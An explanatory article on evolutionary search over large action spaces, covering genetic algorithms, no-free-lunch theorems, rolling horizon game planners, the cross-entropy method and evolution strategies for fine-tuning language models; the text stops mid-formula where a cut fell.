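# Evolutionary search over large action spaces and how it fails

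## What is evolutionary search, and when is an action space large?

Evolutionary search is a family of methods for finding good solutions by trial and error. The search keeps a set of candidate solutions, called the population. It scores each candidate with a fitness function and makes new candidates by altering or combining those that scored well. Engineers and computer scientists use it when there are too many possibilities to list and no formula gives the best one. They have applied it to plans in strategy games, the numerical settings of neural networks, and more recently computer programs that a language model rewrites. Two failures recur in these uses. The population may lose its variety before it reaches a good solution, which researchers call premature convergence, and the fitness function may reward something other than what the designers wanted.

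### One generation by hand

Nearly every version of evolutionary search runs the same loop, which *Evolutionary Algorithms* (Eiben and Smith, 2012) describes. It starts from a population of random candidates. An evaluator (the code, simulator or model that computes fitness) scores each one. Selection then picks parents, with fitter candidates more likely to be chosen. Crossover combines pieces of two parents into a child, and mutation makes a small random change to a single candidate. The evaluator scores the children, and a replacement rule decides which of the old and new candidates form the next population. The loop repeats until some candidate is good enough or the budget runs out.

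Four strings of five binary digits are enough to illustrate evolutionary search. The numbers come from TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm*, a high-school teaching sheet that follows an example by David Goldberg. Each string stands for a whole number from 0 to 31, and its fitness is the square of that number. Selection works like a roulette wheel on which each string's slice is proportional to its fitness, and four spins fill the four parent slots.

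| String | Number | Fitness | Share of the wheel | Expected copies | Copies drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01101 | 13 | 169 | 14.4% | 0.58 | 1 |
| 11000 | 24 | 576 | 49.2% | 1.97 | 2 |
| 01000 | 8 | 64 | 5.5% | 0.22 | 0 |
| 10011 | 19 | 361 | 30.9% | 1.23 | 1 |

The algorithm pairs the parents at random, then swaps the digits after a random cut in each pair. Cutting 0110|1 and 1100|0 after the fourth digit gives 01100 and 11001. Cutting 11|000 and 10|011 after the second gives 11011 and 10000. The four children stand for 12, 25, 27 and 16, with fitness 144, 625, 729 and 256, and they replace the four parents. Average fitness rises from 292.5 to 438.5, and the best fitness from 576 to 729.

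The loop needs mutation because selection can remove a digit that crossover cannot restore. The sheet carries out no mutation, and this happens in its next round. The best possible string is 11111, with fitness 961, and 11011 lacks only the middle 1. Among the children, only the weakest, 01100, has a 1 in the middle, and it gets no copies in the next selection. Every string then has a 0 there, and since crossover only rearranges digits still in the population, no later string can beat 11011. Mutation can bring the digit back, though slowly. *A genetic algorithm tutorial* (Whitley, 1994) puts the usual rate below 1% per digit, and at 1% the middle digit would flip somewhere in a population of four about once in 25 generations.

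Eiben and Smith describe another common replacement rule, which ranks parents and children together and keeps the top group. Here that rule would keep 11011, 11001, 11000 and 10011, for an average of 573 instead of 438.5. It would also eliminate every 1 in the middle position a generation sooner.

### Plans, policies and programs

Several groups developed this loop independently. According to Eiben and Smith, Alan Turing proposed a "genetical or evolutionary search" in 1948. Hans-Joachim Bremermann had run computer experiments on the idea by 1962. In Germany in the 1960s, Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel invented evolution strategies, which vary lists of real numbers. In the United States, Lawrence Fogel introduced evolutionary programming, and John Holland introduced the genetic algorithm, which usually works on strings like those above. John Koza's genetic programming, which evolves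 computer programs represented as trees, followed in the early 1990s. Around the same time, researchers began to treat all four methods as variants of one technique. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning* (Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette, 1999) surveyed its use on agents that learn from reward.

To run the loop, a user needs only a way to write a candidate down and a way to score it. The written form is the genotype, which mutation and crossover vary. The genotype stands for the phenotype, which the evaluator scores. In the example, 11000 is a genotype and 24 is its phenotype.

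When the candidate is a plan, meaning a fixed sequence of actions, the genotype is that sequence and the phenotype is what happens when a simulator runs it. A policy is a rule that chooses an action from what the system observes. The rule is often a neural network, in which case the genotype is the list of its connection weights and the phenotype is how an agent controlled by the network behaves. For a program, the genotype is the code and the phenotype is what the code does when it runs. For a prompt, which is a set of written instructions to a language model, the genotype is the wording and the phenotype is the model's answers, which the evaluator scores.

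A plan can go wrong as soon as events differ from the simulation, whereas a policy can respond to what actually happens. Planning also needs an explicit model of what each action does, but the evaluator can score a policy without one by letting the agent act and adding up the reward.

Many genotypes can produce the same phenotype. Moriarty and colleagues use a grid of 25 squares in which an agent starts at the top left, moves only right or down, and collects the number on each square it enters until it steps off the edge. The simplest policy is a table with one move for each square, so there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible tables. The best total is 17, and one route that earns it takes eight moves to reach the bottom right corner, where either move leaves the grid. That route fixes only eight entries of the table. The other 17 entries can each hold either move, so 131,072 genotypes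 produce the same behaviour and score, and a mutation to any of those 17 entries changes neither.

### How large is large

The action space is the set of actions, or combinations of actions, open to a system at a decision. In a strategy game where a player takes five actions per turn, with 60 options for each, a turn has 60⁵ possible sequences, or about 778 million. Many of these are the same turn in a different order, but dividing by the 120 orders of five actions still leaves about 6.5 million. A simulator that scores a thousand sequences per second would need nine days to score all 778 million. A player with one second to move could check only about one in 778,000. Planning two turns ahead squares the number of sequences, and scoring them all would take about 19 million years.

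Real games have much larger action spaces than the invented example. *Generating Diverse and Competitive Play-Styles for Strategy Games* (2021) reports an average of about 54 possible actions at each decision in Tribes, an open-source version of the mobile game *The Battle of Polytopia*. It lists roughly 10⁷ ways to play a turn early in the game, 10²³ ways late in the game, and about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways to play a whole two-player game of 50 turns. Each decision has no more options than in the invented example, but the count grows because a late turn combines so many decisions. With 54 options each, fourteen decisions are enough to pass 10²³.

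The space of possible texts is larger still. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. For comparison, Whitley repeats an estimate of 2⁴⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, for the effective search space of chess.

Methods that have to list every option fail at this scale. Tree search, the classic way for a program to play a game, branches on each available move before it looks deeper, so it struggles when a single turn has millions of moves. Evolutionary planning alters whole sequences of moves and doesn't need to list the options. *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) concludes that the number of branches does not affect evolutionary planning, but this overstates the advantage of avoiding the list. An evolutionary planner still faces just as many possible sequences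 as tree search, and it can also score only a tiny fraction of them.

A large space can still be easy to search if good candidates are common. If one sequence in a hundred is good, 300 random draws will find at least one about 95% of the time, whether the space holds a million sequences or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. Whitley's claim that random search is impractical therefore applies when good solutions are sparse relative to the space. The time needed to score each candidate also matters. He calculates that if an evaluation takes an hour, 10,000 evaluations take more than a year and allow only about 50 generations of 200 candidates. At that speed, a space of a million candidates is already large, while one of 778 million may be manageable with a fast simulator and no deadline. It is therefore useful to call an action space large when the feasible number of evaluations covers so little of it that random draws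 would probably miss every good candidate.

### Landscapes and local optima

Researchers picture the problem as a fitness landscape, in which every genotype is a point whose height is its fitness. A genotype's neighbours are the genotypes one small change away. A local optimum is a peak that is not the highest. No small change improves that genotype, though better ones exist elsewhere.

The location of the peaks depends on both the problem and how candidates are written down. Suppose fitness is highest at 16 and falls by one for each step away from it. On the number line, the only peak is at 16. In binary, however, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so all five digits differ. Flipping one digit of 01111 gives 31, 7, 11, 13 or 14, all farther from 16 than 15 is. A search that flips one digit at a time and accepts only improvements will therefore get stuck if it reaches 15.

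Selection usually leaves weak candidates some chance to reproduce because otherwise, Eiben and Smith warn, the search can become too greedy and get stuck in a local optimum. They describe a typical run in which candidates start out scattered over the landscape, soon leave the low-fitness regions, and end up crowded around a few peaks, some of which may be only local optima. The run shifts from exploration, which tests regions not yet tried, to exploitation, which concentrates on the surroundings of what already works. Too much exploration wastes evaluations, and too much exploitation commits the population to whichever hill it climbed first. Fitness tends to rise fast and then flatten, so the second half of a long run usually brings much less improvement than the first.

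### Why search needs structure

How much can any search method promise when nothing is known about the landscape? Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that on average it can promise nothing. Their theorem assumes a finite set of candidates and a finite set of fitness values. The method learns about the problem only by asking for the fitness of candidates, and only distinct candidates count towards its budget. Its performance may be any function of the list of values it has obtained; computing time is ignored. The average gives equal weight to every possible assignment of fitness values to candidates. Under these conditions, for any two methods a and b, any number of evaluations m and any list d of m fitness values,

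Σ P(d | f, m, a) = Σ P(d | f, m, b),

where each sum runs over all possible fitness functions f, and P is the probability that the method obtains the list d when it makes m evaluations on f.

To see why, take three candidates, each with fitness 0 or 1, which allows eight fitness functions. Whichever candidate a method tries first scores 1 in four of the eight functions. In the other four, whichever candidate it tries next scores 1 in two. Every method therefore finds a 1 within two tries in six of the eight cases, because the first value carries no information about the rest. The same holds for any number of candidates. Averaged over all functions, a method that always moves uphill finds high points no faster than one that always moves downhill, and neither beats random search.

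Nobody faces all possible functions, so it matters whether the theorem also holds for smaller classes of them. Igel and Toussaint (2001), in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, build on a sharper version of the theorem. When all functions in a class are equally likely, the theorem holds for that class if and only if the class is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling any function's fitness values among the candidates always gives a function in the class. Very few classes qualify. For functions that assign 0 or 1 to strings of three binary digits, their formula gives 511 qualifying classes out of roughly 10⁷⁷.

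That count alone would not settle much, since practical problems might happen to fall in the rare classes. Their better argument concerns neighbours. Suppose that in some class of problems a small change to a candidate never moves fitness all the way from the worst value to the best. Some shuffle would put the worst candidate next to the best, which breaks the rule, so the class is not closed and the theorem does not apply to it. Most problems that engineers care about plausibly obey a rule of this kind. (For functions of real numbers the theorem fails outright apart from a few extreme cases, as *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) shows, but computers store numbers to finite precision, so this is less of an escape than it sounds.)

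If the no free lunch theorem doesn't hold for a class of problems, some search methods do better than others on that class, but evolutionary search isn't necessarily one of them. Wolpert and Macready argue that the existence of structure doesn't justify any particular method, because the structure has to be known and the method has to match it. Evolutionary search assumes certain kinds of structure. Mutation helps if near copies of fit candidates tend to be fit, and crossover helps if the pieces that serve one candidate well also serve another.

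In the example of the squared numbers, the bet is a good one. The five strings one flip away from 11000 have an average fitness of 481, against about 317 for all the strings other than 11000. If we shuffle the other 31 fitness values at random among the other strings, the space stays the same size and has just as many good strings, but the expected fitness of a neighbour drops to about 317. Breeding from 11000 is then no better than drawing at random. The extreme case is a combination lock, where one candidate scores 1 and all others score 0, so selection can't favour one candidate over another until the search has already found the answer.

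Wolpert and Macready also warned, based on their result, that good performance on a few sample problems is weak evidence about performance on different ones. This applies to experiments with evolutionary search as much as to any others.

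## How does evolution search for plans?

Rolling horizon evolution replans before each action, so events the simulator failed to predict do less damage. Perez Liebana, Samothrakis and colleagues introduced this approach in *Rolling horizon evolution versus tree search for navigation in single-player real-time games* (2013), and it became a standard method for programs that play games they have never seen.

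### Rolling horizon evolution

The version that Gaina, Devlin and colleagues (2020) describe in *Rolling Horizon Evolutionary Algorithms for General Video Game Playing* works as follows:

1. Create a population of random action sequences, all of the same length.
2. Run each sequence in a simulator from the current state of the game and score the state it leads to. A win scores 1, a loss scores 0, and anything else gets the game score scaled to lie between them.
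3. Breed new sequences by crossover and mutation, score them, keep the best, and repeat until time runs out, typically after 40 milliseconds.
4. Play the first action of the best sequence in the real game.
5. Delete the first action of every sequence, add a random action at the end, and return to step 2 from the new state.

If the best sequence is left, left, shoot, right, the agent moves left and starts its next plan with left, shoot, right. The simplest versions skip step 5 and begin each decision with a new random population, which discards most of the previous search. Shifting also has a flaw, because a sequence that began with "right" was scored with the agent going right. After the agent goes left, the rest of that sequence starts from a state it was never tested in. Gaina and colleagues suggest keeping only the sequences that share the chosen first action. Even without that refinement,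 shifting was associated with the highest win rates in 17 of their 20 games.

The method needs no training, only a simulator that is fast and easy to copy. Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) recommend considering it partly for that reason in *AI and Wargaming*, a report for the UK Ministry of Defence. They estimate that a single training run of AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing itself, costs more than $250,000. However, a planner has to run simulations again at every decision.

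### How much of the work does evolution do?

An agent with 40 milliseconds per move may have hardly any time to evolve a plan. In *Analysis of Vanilla Rolling Horizon Evolution Parameters in General Video Game Playing*, Gaina, Liu and colleagues (2017) tested the basic method on 20 small arcade and puzzle games, playing each game 100 times per setting. The agent could simulate 480 single steps before each move. With sequences of 20 actions, the average win rate rose from 33.2% with a population of one to 47.5% with a population of 20.

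This result is weak evidence for evolving large populations, because 480 steps are only enough to try 24 sequences of 20 actions, which leaves a population of 20 with room for four children. The experiment also included an agent that tried 24 random sequences and played the first action of the best one. It won 46.6% of its games, and with standard errors of about 2.4 points, there is no sign that evolution improved on this. With four times as many steps, enough for four generations, the evolutionary agent won 48.3%.

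Random sampling does surprisingly well here, given that five actions allow 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20. This is probably because the agent plans again after each action, so it only has to get the first action of each plan right, and it has at most five to choose from.

The same study compared these agents with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible moves one node at a time and evaluates each new node by simulating play from it, usually with random moves. On the same budget, tree search won 41.5% of its games. It trailed random sampling only in the ten games without randomness, where it won 22.2% against 32.9%. In the ten games with randomness, both won about 60%. Tree search also earned more points than random sampling under the competition's scoring system, which ranks agents game by game, so random sampling's higher average win rate doesn't make it the better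 all-round player.

Later versions added many options, such as random play after each sequence or a population that starts from the result of a tree search. *Statistical Tree-based Population Seeding for Rolling Horizon EAs* (2020) reports that starting from a tree search beats the basic method across 20 games. By 2020, Gaina and colleagues had counted about 400 million combinations of settings, and they used a second evolutionary search to tune the settings for each game. The win rate rose from 65% to 84% in *Sea Quest* and from 11% to 41% in *Camel Race*. In *Escape* it fell from 46% to 32%, even though the tuning started from the best known settings. The tuner scored each combination on only five plays, and the researchers believe that some worse settings replaced better ones by luck.

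### Why plans are hard to recombine

Suppose a key lies two squares up and two squares to the right of an agent. Two parent plans, "up, up, right, right, take" and "right, right, up, up, take", both fetch it. If crossover cuts them after the second action and swaps the remaining actions, the children are "up, up, up, up, take" and "right, right, right, right, take". Both children miss the key because each half of a parent plan worked only with that parent's other half.

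The effect of an action in a plan depends on the state in which it is taken. "Take", for example, is useful only on the square with the key. Changing an early action alters the state in which every later action takes effect. This weakens the assumption behind crossover, that pieces which work well in one candidate will also work well in another. Mutations also differ in their effects, because changing the first action may produce an entirely different course of events, while changing the last is a small step in the landscape. One of the mutation options that Gaina and colleagues include favours early actions because changing them causes the largest disturbance.

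Some children aren't legal plans. For example, an order to move a knight fails if an earlier action has already moved it. The video games above treat an impossible action as "do nothing", which keeps every sequence valid but fills some of them with wasted moves. In a game with only a few actions per turn, each using significant resources, the search needs to repair illegal plans.

### Evolving a whole turn

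*Hero Academy* is a game of this kind. Two players command fighters, archers, healers and wizards on a board of 45 squares, and each spends five action points per turn in any order, on one unit or several. Each action has about 60 options, so a turn has as many possible sequences as in the earlier example. In 2016, Justesen, Mahlmann and Togelius proposed evolving the whole turn and then playing all five actions in *Online Evolution for Multi-Action Adversarial Games*.

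The population held 100 turns, each a sequence of five actions. In each generation the algorithm removed the worse half and paired each survivor with a random partner to produce a child. For each of the child's five positions, it copied the action from a randomly chosen parent. If that action was illegal, it tried the other parent's action, then both parents' next actions, and finally a random legal action. It also changed an action in one child in ten. Fitness was a handwritten formula that compared the health, equipment and positions of the two sides' units at the end of the turn.

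Each program had one processor and six seconds per turn. Each pair of programs played 100 games, with both hidden cards and randomness switched off. A draw counted as half a win.

| Opponent | How it chose a turn | Distinct turn outcomes it evaluated | Evolution's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random actions | not reported | 100% |
| Greedy Action | Best immediate action, five times over | not reported | 90% |
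| Greedy Turn | Depth-first search through complete turns | 579,912 | 80.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | A tree with one action per level | 201 | 98% |

Evolution evaluated an average of 9,344 distinct outcomes per turn. Tree search ran about 258,000 iterations per turn but reached almost no complete turns, because it had to try every action at a node before it could search beyond any of them. With 60 options, that is 60 nodes for the first action, 3,600 for the second and 216,000 for the third. Its deepest branches barely reached the opponent's reply.

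Greedy Turn evaluated 62 times as many outcomes as evolution did, so it lost for a different reason. Its depth-first search varies the last action first and the opening action last. With 60 options per action, about 13 million turns share the same opening action, or some 540,000 if the order of the other four doesn't matter. By this rough count, Greedy Turn had time to search little beyond the turns that include its top-ranked opening action. Evolution could change any of the five actions at any moment, so its much smaller sample was spread over more of the space.

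However, the sample was smaller than it should have been. Evolution ran 3,693 generations per turn with 50 children each, or about 185,000 children, but only about 5% of them led to a new outcome. Justesen and colleagues concluded that the search got stuck in a local optimum very quickly and would have played almost as well with much less time.

The 98% win rate against tree search also overstates evolution's advantage. In a follow-up, *Playing Multi-Action Adversarial Games*, Justesen, Mahlmann and colleagues built two tree searches that explore less. One always follows the branch that currently looks best. The other divides its time into five phases and, after each phase, commits to one action and discards the alternatives. Evolution won 42% of its games against the first and 52% against the second, and neither result differs significantly from an even match. The researchers then varied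 the number of actions per turn, with two seconds of search time. At ten or more actions, evolution won at least 55% of its games against every tree search. So evolution's advantage over well-adapted tree search seems to appear only when turns are long, and even then it is modest.

Evolution also showed a weakness against human volunteers, winning 14 of 55 completed games. It split its games evenly with self-described beginners and lost all 16 against experts. Its fitness function stops at the end of its own turn and doesn't account for what the opponent can do next. Including simulated replies in the fitness hadn't improved play, because there were so many possible replies that a few random ones provided very little information.

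Later methods combine the two approaches. Baier and Cowling describe a tree search in which each node is a complete turn and each branch is a mutation of that turn, and they call this method the best approach to such games at the time. They extended the search beyond the current turn with simple models of how both players behave, and the extended version beat several baselines on *Hero Academy*.

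Another response is to make the plan shorter. In *Portfolio Online Evolution in StarCraft*, Wang, Chen and colleagues evolve an assignment of ready-made scripts to units. The search chooses among behaviours, and the scripts handle the individual movements. Goodman and colleagues estimate that scripts can speed up planning by orders of magnitude, but the search can't find any plan that the scripts don't allow.

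### The cross-entropy method

In the plans described so far, each action is chosen from a list. A robot's actions are usually real numbers, such as the force at each joint, and crossover isn't an obvious way to combine them. In *Rolling Horizon methods for Games with Continuous States and Actions*, Samothrakis, Roberts and colleagues plan with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that adapts the shape of the region it samples from. The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the 1990s, is a related but simpler technique. It carries a probability distribution over plans from one round to the next and draws each new population from that distribution.

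Let a plan be a list of H numbers, a₁ to a_H. For each time step t, the method stores a mean μₜ and a variance σₜ². One round has four steps:

1. Draw N plans, with each action aₜ from a normal distribution with mean μₜ and variance σₜ².
2. Score every plan in the simulator.
3. Keep the K plans with the highest scores.
4. Refit the distribution to them, where both sums run over the K plans kept:

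μₜ′ = (1/K) Σ aₜ

σₜ′² = (1/K) Σ (aₜ − μₜ′)²

After a few rounds, the agent executes the first action of the mean plan, shifts the remaining actions forward by one step and searches again, as in rolling horizon evolution.

The search can go wrong even when a plan has a single action, a. Suppose the plan's fitness is the larger of 5 − (a − 1)² and 10 − 4(a − 6)², which gives a broad peak of height 5 at a = 1 and a narrow one of height 10 at a = 6. The search starts with mean 0 and variance 4, and its eight draws happen to be −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their scores are −11, −4, 1, 4, 5, 4, 1 and −4. The best three draws are 0, 1 and 2, so the new mean is 1 and the new variance is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. This one update nearly rules out the better solution, because it cuts the chance that a draw lands close enough to 6 to score above 5 from about one in 140 to about one in a million.

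The variance can also shrink too soon when fitness improves in only one direction. Suppose fitness always rises as a increases, and the method keeps the best tenth of a very large sample. The top tenth of a normal distribution lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and its own standard deviation is only 0.411 times the original. The first step is therefore 1.755σ, where σ is the initial standard deviation, and each later step is 0.411 times as long as the one before. The steps add up to 1.755σ/(1 − 0.411), or about 3σ, so the search never gets farther than that from where it began, even though fitness is still rising there.

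Chance alone has a similar effect in small samples. If all plans are equally good, the K survivors are a random sample, and the variance given by the formula above falls on average to (K − 1)/K of its old value each round. With K = 3, the expected variance after ten rounds is under 2% of its starting value.

Users can keep more plans per round, set a minimum variance, or move the mean and variance only part of the way towards their new values. All of these slow the search. A planner that replans at every step can also restart with a wide distribution each time, which limits the damage to one decision.

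### When the simulator is learned

Game programs can often use the game itself as a simulator, but robots can't, so engineers may train a neural network, called a world model, on recorded experience to predict what each action will do. Its predictions are worst for situations that rarely occur in the recordings, and a planner can propose plans that lead to those situations.

Searching for the highest predicted reward also favours plans whose rewards the model overestimates. Suppose that every plan would really earn 10, and that the model's predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest prediction will be about 13.1 among 10 plans and about 16.5 among 1,000, but the chosen plan will earn 10 in either case. Real plans do differ in quality, so selection usually finds some true improvement as well, but the more the errors vary compared with the true rewards, the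 more of the apparent gain comes from error. Evolution can make this worse than random sampling does, because a mutated copy of an overrated plan will often be overrated too.

One response is to train several models and average their predictions. If five models make independent errors, the error of their average has a standard deviation of about 0.9 instead of 2, and the best of 1,000 plans would appear to be worth 12.9. Chua, Calandra and colleagues combined such an ensemble with the cross-entropy method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018). A planner can also lower a plan's score where the models disagree, which steers the search away from plans that reach unfamiliar states. But models trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and then neither the average nor the disagreement reveals it.

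Shorter plans help because errors accumulate. If each step adds an error of 0.1 and enlarges the existing error by 20%, the total is about 0.7 after five steps and about 118 after 30. But a short plan can miss a reward that lies further ahead. Gaina and colleagues describe the same trade-off even with perfect simulators. Short sequences generally suit games with frequent rewards, while games with rare rewards need long ones.

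Planners therefore often look a few steps ahead and use a second network to estimate the reward after that. This moves part of the problem into the second network. *Evolutionary Action Selection for Gradient-based Policy Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach to the extreme by evolving one action at a time, with a learned estimate of all future reward as the fitness function. The evolved action always scores at least as well as the original on that estimate, but it is actually better only if the estimate is right. The method discards stored actions whose estimated reward is no longer higher than that of the current policy's choice. This removes outdated actions, but not those that the network still overestimates. The method still performed well on four simulated movement tasks, so such errors don't always make it fail.

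### Plans in ordinary language

*Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) introduced Mind Evolution, which evolves plans written as text, such as travel itineraries. A language model writes the first population. A handwritten program checks each plan against the constraints of the task, such as a budget or opening hours, and returns a score and a list of violations. To make a child, the model reads one or more parent plans and their violations, criticises the plans and writes a revised one. The population is divided into several islands, subpopulations that evolve mostly apart and occasionally exchange good plans.

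Using a language model to combine plans avoids much of the trouble with crossover. A mechanical cut would produce an itinerary in which the traveler leaves Rome on Tuesday and checks out of a Paris hotel on Wednesday. A language model can take the hotel from one parent and the route from another, then adjust the dates.

The researchers tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model of the time, on three planning tasks. In TravelPlanner, it had to arrange transport, meals and accommodation within a budget. In Trip Planning, it had to order cities to fit the available flights, and in Meeting Planning, it had to schedule meetings across a city. One comparison method generated up to 800 independent plans and kept the best. The other revised plans repeatedly in separate threads, without selecting or recombining plans across threads. Both used the same checking program as Mind Evolution. The table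 gives the share of validation problems that each method solved.

| Task | Best of many independent plans | Repeated revision | Mind Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 55.6% | 82.8% | 95.6% |
| Trip Planning | 77.2% | 74.4% | 96.2% |
| Meeting Planning | 69.4% | 62.0% | 85.0% |

A single attempt solved 5.6% of the TravelPlanner problems. Running the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the problems that Flash had failed raised the success rate above 98% on all three tasks. These models are now old, and a stronger one would presumably need less search to reach the same rates. The comparison between methods is more informative, because all three methods used the same model and checker, and selection with recombination beat both alternatives on every task. This result applies to problems whose constraints a program can check in full. An itinerary that satisfies the checker may still be unenjoyable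 for travellers.

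## How does evolution search for policies with millions or billions of parameters?

When a policy is a neural network, evolutionary search varies the network's parameters, or weights, instead of a sequence of actions. A network that plays video games may have millions of weights, and a language model has billions. Most evolutionary work at this scale uses an evolution strategy, which keeps one current setting of the weights, scores many random perturbations of it, and moves the weights towards those that scored well.

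### Estimating a gradient from scores

Let θ be the current list of d weights and f the fitness function. Let ε be a list of d independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ set the size of the perturbation. One candidate is then θ + σε. An evolution strategy tries to raise the average fitness of such candidates,

J(θ) = E[f(θ + σε)],

where E stands for the average over all possible draws of ε. To know which way to move θ, the method needs the gradient of J, the list of d slopes that points in the direction of steepest increase.

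Write x for a candidate. The average multiplies each f(x) by the probability density of drawing x, which is proportional to exp(−|x − θ|²/2σ²). Only this density contains θ, so the derivative never acts on f. Differentiating the density multiplies it by (x − θ)/σ², and since x − θ = σε, that factor equals ε/σ. The gradient is therefore

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[f(θ + σε) ε].

In practice the method draws n perturbations, multiplies each by its score, averages the results and takes a small step in that direction. It usually subtracts the average score from each score before multiplying. This barely changes the expected step, because ε has mean zero, but it removes a lot of noise.

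Because the formula needs only scores, f can have jumps or flat stretches. Suppose there is one weight, and fitness is 1 if the weight is positive and 0 otherwise. At θ = −1 the ordinary slope is zero, so it doesn't show which way to move the weight. With σ = 1, about 16% of candidates land above zero, and the formula gives a slope of 0.24 towards them. However, the method optimises the average fitness of a neighbourhood, so a peak much narrower than σ has little effect on that average.

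### Noise in the weights or in the actions

Reinforcement learning usually explores by varying actions instead. A policy-gradient method lets the policy pick each action at random, using probabilities that the network computes, and then makes the actions from high-scoring episodes more likely. For an episode with T steps and total reward R, its basic estimate of the gradient is

R × Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

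where the sum runs over the steps, and π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ. Every step adds a random term, even if the action had no effect on the reward.

Suppose a policy has one weight, θ, and moves right with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ) at each step and left otherwise. At θ = 0, both moves are equally likely. The reward is 1 if the first move is right and 0 otherwise, so the true gradient is 0.25. After subtracting the average reward, the gradient estimate from one episode has a standard deviation of about 2.5 if the episode lasts 100 steps and about 25 if it lasts 10,000. These are 10 and 100 times the true gradient.

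An evolution strategy perturbs the weight once per episode and can let the policy always take its likelier action. Its noise is then about 0.75 times its signal at either length, because later moves add no randomness. Taking more actions per step adds none either. For a robot that sets 20 joints per step, action noise adds 20 random terms at each step, while weight noise adds none.

This example makes weight noise look better than it is, because perturbing d weights adds noise in d directions. Policy-gradient methods can also reduce their noise, for instance by subtracting a learned prediction of the reward. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) cites a theoretical analysis by Vemula and colleagues that compares the two kinds of exploration. The complexity of exploring with weight noise grows with the square of the number of weights, while with action noise it grows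 with the square of the number of action dimensions and the fourth power of the episode length. By that analysis, weight noise should suit small networks and long episodes.

Early successes involved fairly small networks. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Tim Salimans and colleagues, 2017) applied evolution strategies to deep networks for control tasks and games. According to Qiu and colleagues, the method performed about as well as reinforcement learning but needed more samples. It also ran well across many machines, because each machine can regenerate every perturbation from a shared random seed and the machines only have to exchange scores. Qiu and colleagues give the population size as 10,000, while Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues give a maximum of 1,440 in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025).

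The same year, Felipe Petroski Such and colleagues evolved networks of over four million weights, the largest that a traditional evolutionary algorithm had produced. Their genetic algorithm used only mutation and did not estimate a gradient. *Deep Neuroevolution* (2017) reports that the algorithm did well on Atari video games and on controlling a simulated humanoid.

### Thirty samples in a billion dimensions

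Language models have about a thousand times as many weights, and a linear fitness function shows why that looks hopeless. Let fitness be g · θ, where g is the true gradient, scaled to length 1. A perturbation εᵢ changes the score in proportion to zᵢ = g · εᵢ, its component along g. After subtracting the score of the unperturbed weights, the estimate from n perturbations is

ĝ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ εᵢ.

Along g, the estimate is the average of zᵢ², which is 1 in expectation. In each of the other d − 1 directions, it is the average of n products of independent random numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The expected squared length of the whole estimate is 1 + 2/n + (d − 1)/n, or (n + d + 1)/n, where the 2/n comes from the scatter of zᵢ². Dividing the useful part by the whole length gives the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient, which is about

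√(n / (n + d + 1)).

A cosine of 1 means perfect alignment and 0 means a right angle. With n = 30 and d = 10⁹, the cosine is 0.00017, so the weights move about 5,800 units sideways for each unit of progress. Raising the cosine to 0.5 would take about 333 million perturbations per step. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) derive nearly the same formula in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, with n + 2 in place of n in the numerator. They estimate that backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, takes only about twice as much computation as running the network.

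Dimension also limits how large the perturbations can be. A perturbation has length roughly σ√d, so if σ stays fixed as networks grow, candidates land farther from the current parameters, where fitness may behave differently. Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the expected update approaches the true gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d. If σ shrinks more slowly, the error can grow without limit even on some smooth functions.

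### It works anyway

Qiu and colleagues used a population of only 30 to fine-tune language models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. They perturbed every parameter and had each perturbed model answer training questions, always choosing the most likely next token. They then rescaled the models' 30 scores to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and used them to weight the perturbations.

The task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The researchers compared evolution with two policy-gradient methods. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy and usually relies on a second network to predict reward. GRPO doesn't use the second network and compares several answers to the same question. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

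| Model | Before tuning | PPO | GRPO, better of two settings | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
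| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

All methods evaluated the same number of training samples. The researchers tuned the settings of PPO and GRPO for each model but used the same settings for all the evolution runs. The results leave open why 30 perturbations were enough and whether evolution is really this much better than reinforcement learning.

### Why thirty can be enough

Sideways movement does harm only if it changes fitness. Suppose fitness depends on just r of the d directions and curves equally in each of them. With the best step size, a step along the estimate then achieves on average

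n / (n + r + 1)

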